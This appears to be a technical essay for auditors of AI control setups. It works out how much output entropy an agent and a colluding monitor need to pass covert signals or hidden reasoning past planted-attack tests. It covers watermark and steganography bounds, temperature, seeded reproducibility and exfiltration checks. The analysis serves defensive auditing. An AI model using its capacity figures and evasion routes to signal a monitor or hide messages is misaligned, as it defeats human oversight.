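If the agent has only one possible output, the monitor is guessing: at *a* = 1%, it reads a signal in 1% of attacks, the same rate as when there is no signal. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) likewise notes that if a model is deterministic, a watermark that doesn't distort its text has no statistical power.

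Each additional bit of freedom doubles the share of signals that get through, until all of them do. The miss rate reaches zero when no output has a probability above *a*, so that every output has a surprisal of at least log₂(1/*a*) bits, the same number as before. If an output has several times that many bits, an auditor who removes some has no effect on the signal until fewer than log₂(1/*a*) remain. After that, each bit removed halves the chance that the signal gets through.

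### What the formula assumes

The agent and the monitor must share randomness, such as a secret key, that the auditor doesn't have. The analysis by He and colleagues places no limit on how much randomness the two share. Without any, an agent that left its output distribution unchanged couldn't send a signal, because its outputs would look the same to the monitor whether or not it was signaling.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *SIMPLEMARK* that if the model's token probabilities must stay unchanged for each individual key, and not just on average over all keys, no decoder can recover even one bit of a hidden message. An auditor who knew the key could in principle see the distortion that averaging over keys hides. An auditor who doesn't know the key should assume that the agent and monitor share one.

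The limit also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays below *a* for every possible text. Watermarking researchers need this because people can write anything. The assumption also suits collusion, because the auditor chooses the planted attacks and may happen to use wording that a colluding monitor is especially likely to excuse by mistake. A pair that worried only about the agent's usual outputs could do somewhat better than the formula allows. Suppose one output has a probability of 10% and the other 90% is spread over a great many rare ones. At *a* = 1%, the formula gives a miss rate of 9%, but if only the average false-alarm rate on ordinary outputs counts, the miss rate can fall to almost zero (author's calculation).

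The detector of Huang and colleagues needs access to the agent's model and prompt to reach the limit. Without knowledge of the model, the best detector's miss rate may be up to about 37 percentage points higher in the worst case. He, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* that the formula is the limit for every combination of marking method and detector. Their 2026 paper shows that a fixed detector with no knowledge of the model can also reach this limit, provided the shared randomness is designed to fit the model. The auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a monitor from a different developer will miss the signal because it doesn't know the agent's model.

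The formula applies to the whole output at once and assumes that the text arrives unaltered. If somebody may edit the text on the way, the lowest possible miss rate generally rises, and Huang and colleagues give a method for computing it. An early watermarking scheme works even when each token has very little entropy, but it needs a large block of text to survive unchanged. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) presents a scheme that tolerates random substitutions of almost half the tokens, but it requires a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch to have about one bit of entropy each. These are requirements of known schemes, so an auditor can take them as a sign that editing increases the entropy a signal needs, but not as proof that no scheme could work with less.

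### Why entropy alone can mislead

Two outputs with the same entropy can differ greatly in how well they carry a signal. Suppose that an agent gives one standard answer half the time, and that the other half of the probability is spread evenly over 2²⁰ alternatives, which is about a million. The standard answer has a surprisal of 1 bit and each alternative has one of 21 bits, so the entropy is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 21 = 11 bits

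This entropy is well above the 6.6 bits that a signal needs at *a* = 1%, but the miss rate is still 49%, because the standard answer has a probability of 50% and can contribute only 1 percentage point to the success rate. A hundred equally likely outputs have an entropy of only 6.6 bits and a miss rate of zero (author's calculations).

Half the time the output has 21 bits of surprisal, much more than a signal needs, and half the time it has almost none, so no output has the average of 11 bits. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) uses the term "empirical entropy" for the surprisal of the output that the model actually produced. Mazor and colleagues explain that this figure matters for marking because a token can't be tied to a key when it is the only one the model can write.

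An auditor who can't compute the whole sum can still bound the miss rate using the most likely output. If that output has probability *p*, the miss rate is at least *p* − *a*. The number of possible outputs gives another bound, since with *N* outputs at most a share *N* × *a* of the signals can get through. In the example above, the first bound gives the exact miss rate, 49%, while the second, with a million possible outputs, doesn't limit the signals at all (author's calculations).

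The formula averages over occasions and assumes that the agent does not choose when to attack, so a 49% miss rate doesn't mean that the monitor will report 49% of attacks. An agent that could tell when its output left no room for a signal might not attack on those occasions. For a guarantee, the auditor should therefore look at the situations where the agent has the most freedom.

### Longer messages pay the price once

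Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, settled the case in which the sender chooses among *T* different messages or sends none. The lowest miss rate becomes

1 − Σ min(*a*/*T*, P(*x*))

With *T* = 1 this is the zero-bit formula. For larger *T*, the messages share the false-alarm allowance, so each output must have a surprisal of at least log₂(1/*a*) + log₂ *T* for every message to get through. The first term is the surprisal needed to be recognized, which does not depend on the message's length, and the second adds one bit for each bit of the message.

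At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the signal "this is an attack" therefore needs 6.6 bits of surprisal. Choosing one of eight approaches needs 9.6 bits, and the 66 bits of partial products in the long multiplication need about 73 (author's calculations). The fixed 6.6 bits are all of the surprisal that a collusion signal needs and about a tenth of what the hidden arithmetic needs.

A signal that seemed to need one bit needs seven or ten, because the monitor also has to be able to tell that the text contains a message. A model that reads back its own hidden reasoning may not need the extra bits, since it could already know the message is there. The extra bits narrow the gap between signaling and hidden reasoning, but even a short calculation needs several dozen bits.

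An auditor can also use the formula for *T* messages in reverse, to find what an agent with a narrow output cannot signal. With 100 equally likely outputs and *a* = 1%, a single agreed signal always gets through. If the agent has to convey one of eight messages, each output adds at most an eighth of a percent to the chance of getting through, and the miss rate rises to 87.5% (author's calculation). Making prior agreement harder, so that the agent has more to convey, can therefore be as effective as removing some of its possible outputs.

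### How many tokens the signal takes

An auditor would also like to know how much text the agent needs. If each token has an entropy of *h*, the obvious estimate is log₂(1/*a*) divided by *h*. This is too low when *h* is small. Huang and colleagues showed that, for fixed false-alarm and miss rates, the number of tokens grows in proportion to

(1/*h*) × log(1/*h*)

The extra factor has the same cause as the 49% miss rate. When a text has little entropy per token, most of its tokens are predictable and the freedom to vary comes from a few unlikely ones, which a given text may not contain. Suppose every token is a choice between two options, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. Each token then has 0.081 bits of entropy, so 100 tokens have about 8 bits. Although that seems enough at *a* = 1%, there is a 37% chance that all 100 tokens take the common option, and that one text can carry a signal only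 1% of the time. The table continues the example (author's calculations).

| Tokens | Total entropy in bits | Chance of only common tokens | Miss rate at *a* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 37% | 36% |
| 200 | 16 | 13% | 12% |
| 300 | 24 | 5% | 4% |
| 459 | 37 | 1% | 0% |

The obvious estimate would have been 82 tokens.

Earlier analyses of particular watermarks gave a count that grows as 1/*h*². Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, for instance, derive roughly this count for a scheme whose detector adds up per-token scores. The difference is large for predictable text. The next table omits all constants and uses natural logarithms, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful (author's calculations).

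| Entropy per token | (1/*h*) × log(1/*h*) | 1/*h*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 461 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 6,908 | 1,000,000 |

An auditor who wants a guarantee has to use the smaller count. The larger count is for methods that researchers had already built, and a pair of colluding models might find a better method.

Huang and colleagues also compared their method with four earlier ones on Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. At ordinary sampling settings (a temperature of 1) and a false-alarm rate below 2%, their detector needed 15 tokens on average, or about one sentence, while the earlier methods needed between 93 and 386. The comparison favors the new method because its detector had access to the model and did not have to handle edited text. But a colluding monitor might have both advantages.

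The growth law has a serious limitation for auditing because Huang and colleagues assume that tokens are independent and identically distributed. Mazor and colleagues note that tokens in most natural language tend to be correlated and to vary in entropy. If the task forces 99 tokens of a text and leaves the last as an even choice among 100 options, the average entropy is 0.066 bits per token, slightly less than in the example of the two-way choices. At *a* = 1%, however, the miss rate is zero, compared with 36% for 100 tokens with steady entropy (author's calculations).

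The miss-rate formula is safer than the growth law when the auditor can estimate the probabilities of whole outputs. This requires measuring the model, not just counting its tokens.

### If nobody checks the output distribution

So far the agent has had to keep its outputs at their usual frequencies. He and colleagues also calculated the lowest miss rate when the agent may change those frequencies. They measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference it makes to the probability of any event. If the auditor would overlook a change of size *e*, the lowest miss rate falls by *e*, as long as enough outputs have probabilities below *a* to take up the shifted probability.

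With ten equally likely outputs and *a* = 1%, the miss rate is 90%. It falls to 70% if the task would also accept 20 outputs that the agent never normally uses and the auditor would overlook a change of 20 percentage points (author's calculation).

An auditor who looks only at the overall distribution of outputs could miss a twenty-point change, because attacks are rare. If one action in 1,000 is an attack, the agent could change its output completely on every attack and the overall distribution would shift by at most 0.1 percentage points (author's calculation). Detecting such a small shift would take statistical tests over many outputs.

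With no effective check, one unusual choice can be enough. The monitor no longer needs a key, and it needs only one acceptable output that the agent would otherwise write with a probability of at most *a*. If the least likely acceptable output has an ordinary probability of *p*, the lowest miss rate is

1 − min(1, *a*/*p*)

This calculation, like those in the table, is the author's, and it counts false alarms only on the agent's ordinary outputs. The table compares it with the earlier formula at *a* = 1%.

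| Acceptable outputs | Entropy in bits | Miss rate if the distribution must stay unchanged | Miss rate if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 99% | 99% |
| Two, equally likely | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| Two, 99 to 1 | 0.08 | 98% | 0% |
| 100, equally likely | 6.6 | 0% | 0% |
| One at 50%, the rest over 2²⁰ others | 11 | 49% | 0% |

The check makes no difference when outputs are equally likely. With two such outputs, whichever one served as the signal would also make up half of the agent's ordinary outputs, so the monitor could hardly ever act on it. The check does matter when some outputs are rare, because the pair of outputs at 99 to 1 has less than a tenth of a bit of entropy and can still carry the signal every time.

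The signal requires log₂(1/*a*) bits of surprisal in both columns. If the auditor checks the distribution, every output must have at least that much surprisal for the signal to get through every time. If nobody checks, one such output is enough, and it may be one the agent has never written. Measured entropy would not reveal it, because an output with a probability of zero adds nothing to the entropy. The auditor therefore has to consider which outputs the task would accept, as well as which ones the agent usually writes.

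Planted attacks can remove much of this advantage if the auditor writes them in all the acceptable ways, including the unusual ones, because a monitor that excuses one wording will then excuse a planted attack too. To stay hidden, the monitor must keep its false-alarm rate below *a* for every wording. The bound from He and colleagues then limits the share of signals that get through to *N* × *a* for *N* acceptable outputs, however the agent changes its frequencies. For the pair at 99 to 1, the limit is 2% instead of 100% (author's calculations). The method needs enough tests of each wording to expose a monitor that excuses it, so it suits tasks with a handful of acceptable outputs. Free prose has far too many, and a few open words are enough to carry the signal.

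## Measuring how much freedom the model's output has

When a task has too many acceptable outputs to list, an auditor can't add up their probabilities to find how often a signal must fail, but can still estimate their entropy from a sample. Entropy sets a firm limit on the length of a hidden message but is a rougher guide to short signals.

### Why a hidden message can't exceed the output's entropy

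Suppose an agent wants to send one of 2ᵏ equally likely messages, so the message M has *k* bits of entropy. The agent and the monitor share a secret key K, chosen independently of the message. The agent writes an output X without changing how often each output occurs, and the monitor can always work out M from X and K. Then *k* can't be larger than the entropy of the output:

k = H(M | K) ≤ H(M, X | K) = H(X | K) + H(M | X, K) = H(X | K) ≤ H(X)

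The vertical bar means "given". The first step holds because the key is independent of the message. The first inequality holds because adding X to the unknowns can't reduce the uncertainty. H(M | X, K) is zero because the monitor always decodes correctly, and the last step holds because knowing the key can't make the output less predictable on average. Two messages can never share an output under the same key, so the output must be at least as uncertain as the message.

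*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same limit as a rate, the output's entropy divided by its average length. The paper considers an attacker who controls a company's servers and smuggles out a model's weights in ordinary responses. The proof supposes that a message fits into an output with less entropy than the message. Compressing the output would then compress the message further than Shannon's theory allows. The limit holds however long a key the sender and receiver share.

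If the receiver may sometimes decode the wrong message, the output can carry somewhat less. For a message with *q* equally likely values and an error rate *e*, Rinberg and colleagues give a minimum of

log₂ q − h(e) − e log₂(q − 1) bits

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *e*. The 66 bits of partial products in the long multiplication would still need about 59 bits with an error rate of 10% (author's calculation). The formula assumes equally likely messages, so it doesn't lower the 6.6 bits that "this is an attack" needs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

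Research on watermarks has produced a matching result. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Information Embedding*, proved that a watermark that leaves a model's output distribution unchanged can hold at most the entropy of the text. They also proved that, for long enough texts, some scheme reaches this limit while keeping false alarms below *a*, as long as

message bits + log₂(1/a) ≤ total entropy of the text

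A long text with 100 bits of entropy could therefore carry about 93 bits of message at *a* = 1% (author's calculation). The proof assumes that tokens are independent and identically distributed, though He and colleagues note that it extends to some sources with dependent tokens. If the sender may change the distribution, the limit rises to the highest entropy of any distribution the auditor would tolerate.

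All of this concerns averages. For a single output, Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem based on the surprisal of the most likely output. If standard cryptography works, then for every practical detector there is some scheme that hides messages slightly shorter than that surprisal in text the detector flags hardly more often than innocent text. The scheme may be too slow to run, so the theorem shows only that an auditor can't rule out such messages. For an output with 11 bits of entropy whose most likely version appears half the time, that surprisal is one bit (author's calculation).

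### How close real methods come to the limit

The upper bound is of practical interest because recent methods don't fall far short of it. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, compared their method with seven earlier ones on three open models of about seven billion parameters each. The models answered general instructions at a temperature of 1, with no restriction on which tokens they could choose. Each test used 1,000 generated texts of up to 800 tokens.

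| Model | Entropy of ordinary text, bits per token | Hidden bits per token, new method | Share of the information used, new method | Share used, earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 98% | 40–87% |
| Qwen2 | 1.56 | 1.60 | 99% | 44–91% |
| Llama 3 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 99% | 48–93% |

In two rows, the hidden rate exceeds the entropy of ordinary text because the two columns come from different batches. The shares stay below 100% because Pang and Bai calculated them from the surprisal of the texts that held the messages. They also trained a classifier to tell these texts from ordinary ones, and it did little better than guessing. At the Llama 3 rate, an 800-token answer could hold about 540 bits, roughly eight times what the partial products need (author's calculation).

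The receiver in such systems often sees text rather than tokens, which removes a little of the entropy. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, give the example of "mistrust", which a model can write as one token or as "mis" followed by "trust". If a model did each half the time, the choice would have one bit of entropy for someone who sees the tokens and none for someone who sees only the word (author's calculation). On Llama 3 in English and Qwen 2.5 in Chinese, they report capacities that consistently approach the theoretical limit for text. Their gain over the previous method exceeded 160% in English and 25% in Chinese.

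These capacities were achieved by software that takes over the random choice of each token. In Pang and Bai's tests, both ends also had the model's full probabilities and a shared key. A language model trying to hide something in its own writing doesn't control those random draws, and the experiments on hidden reasoning show that models cope badly when they must also think. The figures are therefore an upper limit for an agent. But an auditor who wants a guarantee should use that limit without lowering it, because a reduction based on the weakest method in the table would have been wrong by a factor of more than two.

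Known methods carry far fewer bits when the message has to survive editing. According to Rinberg and colleagues, even the highest-rate watermarks embed only about one bit per block of text, and each block needs roughly 128 bits of surprisal in practice.

### Estimating entropy from samples

To measure the entropy of an agent's output, the auditor collects prompts typical of the agent's work and has the model answer each one many times, at the settings it will run with. For every token, the auditor records the probability the model gave it and converts this to surprisal. The average surprisal over all tokens estimates the entropy per token.

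If the model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 1 and 0.25, their surprisals are 0.15, 1, 0 and 2 bits, an average of 0.79 bits per token (author's calculation). The average from one short text is unreliable, but it becomes more stable as the text gets longer.

Shannon proved a result of this kind for sources whose statistics stay the same over time, which isn't true of a language model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses a later theorem that doesn't need that assumption. At each step, the surprisal of the chosen token may be above or below the entropy of the choice, but the difference is zero on average whatever the model has written so far. The differences at separate steps are therefore uncorrelated, and their average shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of the scatter disappeared within about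 20 tokens. For shorter outputs, Yang and colleagues recommend computing the entropy of every choice in full.

They convert the result to a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens:

B = 2^(entropy per token in bits)

A branching factor of 1 means the model has no choice, and a factor of 2 is equivalent to an even choice between two tokens at every step. The four-token text above has a branching factor of 1.73 (author's calculation).

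Branching factors are easier to picture than bits but can mislead when averaged. If half of an agent's prompts have a branching factor of 1 and half have a factor of 3, the average is 2, which suggests one bit per token. The actual average is 0.79 bits (author's calculation). An auditor should average the bits first and then convert the result to a branching factor. Branching factors also depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so Yang and colleagues warn against comparing raw values between model families. Using the total number of bits in an output avoids this problem.

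The estimates also tend to be too low, which is a more serious concern for auditing. Rare, unpredictable texts contribute to the entropy but may not turn up in a small sample. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, the estimate kept rising, and they advise reading their absolute values as lower bounds. In their main experiments, they also sampled only from the most likely tokens at each step, keeping just enough to cover 90% of the probability. An agent that samples from its whole vocabulary has more freedom than such a test would show.

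### How training narrows the output

A base model has only learned to predict text. Alignment training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Yang and colleagues measured how much freedom this training removes from the model's output, mainly by comparing base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, news articles, stories, texts that had to avoid certain words, and continuations of random strings.

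Alignment training reduced the branching factor by a factor of about 2 to 5 overall. At the start of the output, it fell by as much as a factor of 10, from 12 to 1.2. In bits, that is a drop from 3.58 to 0.26 per token, a loss of more than nine-tenths of the entropy (author's calculation). Model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt mattered much less. More detail didn't always reduce the branching factor, and in the task with banned words, a longer list increased it.

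The size of the reduction varied with the training recipe. OLMo-2 is an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions. For stories by the 7-billion-parameter model, training on example answers cut the branching factor by 42%, and training on preferred and rejected answers cut it by 20%. For stories by the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 15% and 26%.

In a separate set of open models, training on example answers lowered the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and reinforcement learning on human preferences lowered it further to 2.17. These are losses of 0.79 and 0.12 bits per token, respectively (author's calculation). A variant that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's own new answers kept more variety. These results don't establish how much entropy remains after long reinforcement learning on reasoning or agent tasks.

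Models that reason at length before answering had lower branching factors still. Yang and colleagues tested Llama models that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. On multiple-choice questions, their branching factors were lower than those of ordinary aligned models at every length compared. On the science and maths questions, with a temperature of 0.6, the differences were small:

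| Model with 70 billion parameters | Branching factor | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 1.31 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3, aligned | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| Llama trained on R1's outputs | 1.23 | 0.30 |

The bit figures are the author's calculations. In this setting, the aligned model's choices were barely narrower than the base model's, so an auditor shouldn't assume that alignment training always removes at least half the choices. An auditor could also overlook that a reasoning model's long outputs can have high total entropy despite low entropy per token. At these rates, 2,000 tokens of reasoning have about 600 bits of entropy, while a direct answer of 200 tokens has about 71 (author's calculation).

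These measurements used models from 2023 to 2025, none with more than 70 billion parameters. They show how strongly training can narrow a model's output, but they can't replace measuring a current frontier model, which requires its token probabilities. If those aren't public, the developer has to run the test or give the auditor access.

### How many tokens a signal needs

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a signal that gets through every time needs at least 6.6 bits of surprisal in every output, so the average entropy of those outputs must also be at least 6.6 bits. Dividing by the entropy per token gives the minimum number of tokens. The table shows this minimum for Yang and colleagues' branching factors at the start of the output and for Pang and Bai's three models, with the 66 bits of hidden arithmetic for comparison (author's calculations, rounded up to whole tokens).

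| Output | Branching factor | Bits per token | Tokens for a collusion signal | Tokens for the partial products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly aligned model, first tokens | 1.2 | 0.263 | 26 | 251 |
| Llama 3, general instructions | 1.53 | 0.62 | 11 | 107 |
| Mistral v0.3, general instructions | 1.77 | 0.82 | 9 | 81 |
| Qwen2, general instructions | 2.95 | 1.56 | 5 | 43 |
| Base model, first tokens | 12 | 3.58 | 2 | 19 |

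Going from 12 to 1.2 drastically reduces variety for anyone who wants creative writing. For the auditor, it raises the minimum length of a signal from 2 tokens to 26, or from a couple of words to a sentence or two. Most useful answers are longer than that, so alignment training alone can't leave ordinary prose with too little freedom to carry a collusion signal, although it may leave a short answer with too little for hidden arithmetic.

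The 26 tokens are a minimum because a text may contain only common options, as with the two-way choices at 99 to 1. If the rarer option has a probability of 4.5%, which gives the required 0.263 bits per token, a 26-token text has a 31% chance of containing only common options. At that length, the lowest possible miss rate is still about 41%, and bringing it down to zero takes roughly 100 tokens (author's calculations).

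However, underestimating the entropy makes the floor too high. If the true branching factor were 1.3 instead of 1.2, the minimum would fall from 26 tokens to 18 (author's calculation). The floor also applies only if the signal has to get through every time and the agent keeps its usual output frequencies. An auditor can use the calculation to show that a very short output is safe under stated conditions, but shouldn't treat 25 tokens as a safe length in general.

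### What the average leaves out

Entropy is rarely spread evenly over a text. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with outputs of two tokens. In one case, each token is an even choice between two options. In the other, the first token is an even choice among four and determines the second. The branching factor is 2 in both cases, but in the second case all the entropy is in the first token. In a longer text, the auditor should look for the stretch with the most entropy and apply the limit there.

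Entropy also changes with what the model has just read or written. In most of Yang and colleagues' tests, the branching factor fell as the output went on, in both base and aligned models. When they replaced the model's own text with random tokens, the factor jumped and then began to fall again. They also tested a simple agent setting, in which the model received a task, a partial plan and one message about what had happened. The branching factor was higher when the message ruined part of the plan than when it reported that all was going as expected, though the effect was smaller in heavily aligned models. Testing only runs that go as expected would therefore underestimate the freedom of an agent that meets errors and surprises.

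Another limitation of sampling the same prompt repeatedly is that it measures only the randomness in the model's choice of tokens. Suppose an agent reads one of 100 equally likely files and writes a fixed report unique to that file. Repeated sampling with one file would show zero entropy, but the report has 6.6 bits of entropy for a monitor that doesn't know which file the agent read (author's calculation). An auditor should therefore vary everything the agent sees and the monitor doesn't, and add the resulting variety to the estimate.

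A monitor also receives more than the wording of the final answer. Agents usually write their tool calls as text, so the total should include the surprisal of those tokens, even for file names and other details that look unimportant. An agent can do five independent steps in 120 different orders, so the choice of order can carry up to 6.9 bits (author's calculation), which an auditor who measured only the final report would miss. Length can also carry information, but the estimate includes it only if the auditor counts stopping as one of the model's choices.

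The text does not record timing, but if the monitor sees when each message arrives and can distinguish four lengths of pause, each pause can carry up to two bits (author's calculation). The joint entropy of several variables is never more than the sum of their separate entropies, so the auditor can measure the entropy of the text, set an upper limit on the entropy of everything else that reaches the monitor, and add the two to get an upper limit on the total.

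## Lowering the temperature and checking that outputs can be reproduced

When an agent's output has more entropy than a covert message needs, the auditor can try to reduce that entropy, for example by lowering the temperature at which the model samples tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes its highest-scoring token. In theory, anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt then gets the same text, and can check that nobody has altered it.

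### How temperature changes a choice

At each step, the model computes a score *z*ᵢ for every token *i* in its vocabulary. The sampling procedure divides the scores by the temperature *T* and turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With two candidates, odds of 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1 become 9^(1/T) to 1 at temperature *T*. That is 3 to 1 at *T* = 2 and 81 to 1 at *T* = 0.5. The table gives the resulting entropy and, for comparison, the entropy of a choice with odds of 51 to 49 at *T* = 1 (author's calculations).

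| Temperature | Probabilities, starting from 9 to 1 | Entropy in bits | Entropy when starting from 51 to 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 and 0.012 | 0.095 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | Almost 1 and 0 | Almost 0 | 0.97 |
| 0 (in the limit) | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 removes about four-fifths of the entropy from the 9-to-1 choice and almost none from the near-tie. The near-tie keeps at least 0.1 bits until the temperature falls to about 0.009 (author's calculation). Lowering the temperature therefore has the least effect on the choices that can carry the most bits of a message.

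Lowering the temperature can still make short outputs safer. Suppose each token is an independent choice between two options, with 9-to-1 odds at a temperature of 1, and the agent keeps its usual output frequencies. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a signal that always gets through needs at least 44 tokens at a temperature of 1 and 376 at 0.5. If the auditor limits the output to 100 tokens, the signal can always get through at a temperature of 1 but must fail at least 28% of the time at 0.5 (author's calculations).

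Lowering the temperature can also increase the entropy of a whole text. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 90% chance of continuing after the first step and a 10% chance of stopping. If it continues, it writes ten more tokens, each an even choice between two options. The output has 9.5 bits of entropy at a temperature of 1 and 10.0 bits at 0.5, because the model becomes more likely to continue (author's calculation). An auditor who changes the temperature should therefore measure the entropy again.

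### Why outputs vary even at a temperature of zero

In practice, a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different tokens depending on whether the server processes it alone or with other requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the same input 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and produced 80 different outputs.

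The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Say a computer keeps three digits and calculates a token's score by adding 100 and four 0.4s. If it starts with 100, rounding removes each 0.4 after it is added, and the score stays at 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, then 101.6, which it rounds to 102. Another token with a score of 101 would rank above this one in the first case and below it in the second (author's example). Real rounding errors are much smaller, so they change the text only when the two highest scores are almost equal.

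The order of additions differs between runs because the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time, varies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the arithmetic can give the same result every time for inputs of the same shape. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics processors divide up the additions differently depending on the size of the input, and that the small rounding differences spread through the network's layers until they affect a token. Willison (2025) quotes He and Thinking Machines Lab, who consider the varying load on servers, and hence the varying batch size, the primary reason that outputs differ between runs. They add that this also happens on servers that use other kinds of processor.

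Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts, have another source of variation. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the choice of experts can depend on what else is in the batch, because each expert has limited capacity. So one user's text can depend slightly on other users' requests.

The differences occur at only a few points in a text. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, the starting value from which a computer calculates its random numbers. They arranged the responses in a tree that branches wherever two responses diverge. About 95% of the positions in the tree had one continuation and about 5% had two. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on a system they controlled, 99.8% of the positions had only one continuation.

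If branches occur at the same rates in typical text, 100 tokens have up to about 5 bits of variation on the hosted service and 0.2 bits on the controlled system (author's calculation, at one bit per branch). The agent can't control this variation, so it can't use it to signal. But somebody who controls the server could choose between the branches, and the auditor would have trouble telling that choice from a rounding error.

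The variation may also carry information that nobody meant to send. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker could use it to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load. This resembles Lampson's example of a program that leaks data by varying the load on a machine.

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab have written routines that give the same result for a request whatever else is in its batch, and serving software has begun to adopt them, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). With these routines, an auditor who uses the same model, software and hardware can rerun a request and require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect many real services to still need some tolerance for small differences, because they combine different software and several types of graphics processor.

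### Fixing the random draw with a seed

An auditor can also make text reproducible without lowering the temperature, which would reduce variety. At temperatures above zero, the sampling procedure uses random numbers calculated from a seed to select tokens, so anyone who knows the seed can calculate the same numbers.

One common way to sample a token is to lay the token probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and draw a random number in that range. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a draw below 0.9 selects the first token and a higher draw selects the second. The choice has 0.47 bits of entropy for an auditor who doesn't know the random seed, and none for an auditor who does. Rounding can change the selected token only if the draw is very close to the boundary. If rounding moves the boundary by at most 0.001 in either direction, it can affect at most 0.2% of draws (author's calculation).

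Karvonen and colleagues studied another procedure, which adds a random number to each token's score and selects the token with the highest total. When a provider and a trusted copy of the model used the same seed, more than 98% of their tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, there were typically only two or three candidate tokens.

With the seed, the auditor can predict each token, so this check is much stricter than comparing the overall statistics of many outputs, which many different texts would match. If somebody tampers with one response in a thousand, the mismatches show up in that response instead of being lost in an average.

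The check can also confirm that the server used the temperature the auditor requested. For Llama 3.1 8B, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 within a few thousand tokens, even when the provider and the auditor used different graphics processors. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, different processors made this much harder. Detecting that a provider had compressed the model's weights to save memory was easier and took about 300 tokens.

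Some other checks compare the values inside the network instead of the tokens. According to Karvonen and colleagues, these show only that the model's calculations fit the text. A provider could have produced the text some other way and then run the model on it, so an auditor worried about hidden messages also needs to check the sampling.

### Re-running the outputs of a compromised server

Rinberg and colleagues use seeds to defend against an attacker who has taken over a company's server to steal a model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it. The attacker sends the weights to an accomplice who poses as an ordinary user. The company can restrict most routes out of its data center, but it has to let responses through because its business depends on sending them. The attacker can alter any response, and the accomplice can choose the prompts.

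To catch this, a trusted system logs every prompt and response, together with the seed and the versions of the model and code. An isolated server picks records at random and checks them against a trusted copy of the model. If too many tokens differ from those the copy predicts using the logged seed, security staff investigate.

The second server reads the prompt and the logged response in a single pass. At each position, it works out which token the seed would have selected given the logged tokens before it. This is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating text. If the server regenerated the response from the beginning instead, one differing token would lead to a different text, and everything after it would count as a mismatch.

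To allow for rounding, Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely an honest server is to write each token with the given seed. For the procedure that draws a number between 0 and 1, they replace the draw with a narrow bell curve and measure how much of the curve lies in the token's interval. Suppose the boundary between two tokens' intervals is at 0.9, the draw is 0.895 and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.005. The first token has a likelihood of 84% and the second 16%, so an honest server could have written either. If the draw is 0.5, the second token's likelihood is practically zero (author's calculations).

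Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit for all attacks instead of testing the check against particular ones, because a capable attacker might think of a better attack than those tested. If the check would accept *n* different tokens at some position, the attacker can convey at most log₂ *n* bits there, so a position with only one acceptable token conveys nothing. Adding up these limits over all positions gives the limit for the whole response.

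In the version with the best results, a token that fails the likelihood test is classed as "suspicious" if it is among the model's eight highest-scoring tokens and "dangerous" if it is not. A suspicious token can convey at most three bits, because there are only eight candidates. The main results include only settings in which fewer than 0.5% of tokens were suspicious.

The researchers tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen mixture-of-experts models, the larger with 30 billion. To find the normal range of variation, they generated up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts on honest servers. For the larger Qwen model, the check reduced the information an attacker could get through to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. The check performed slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

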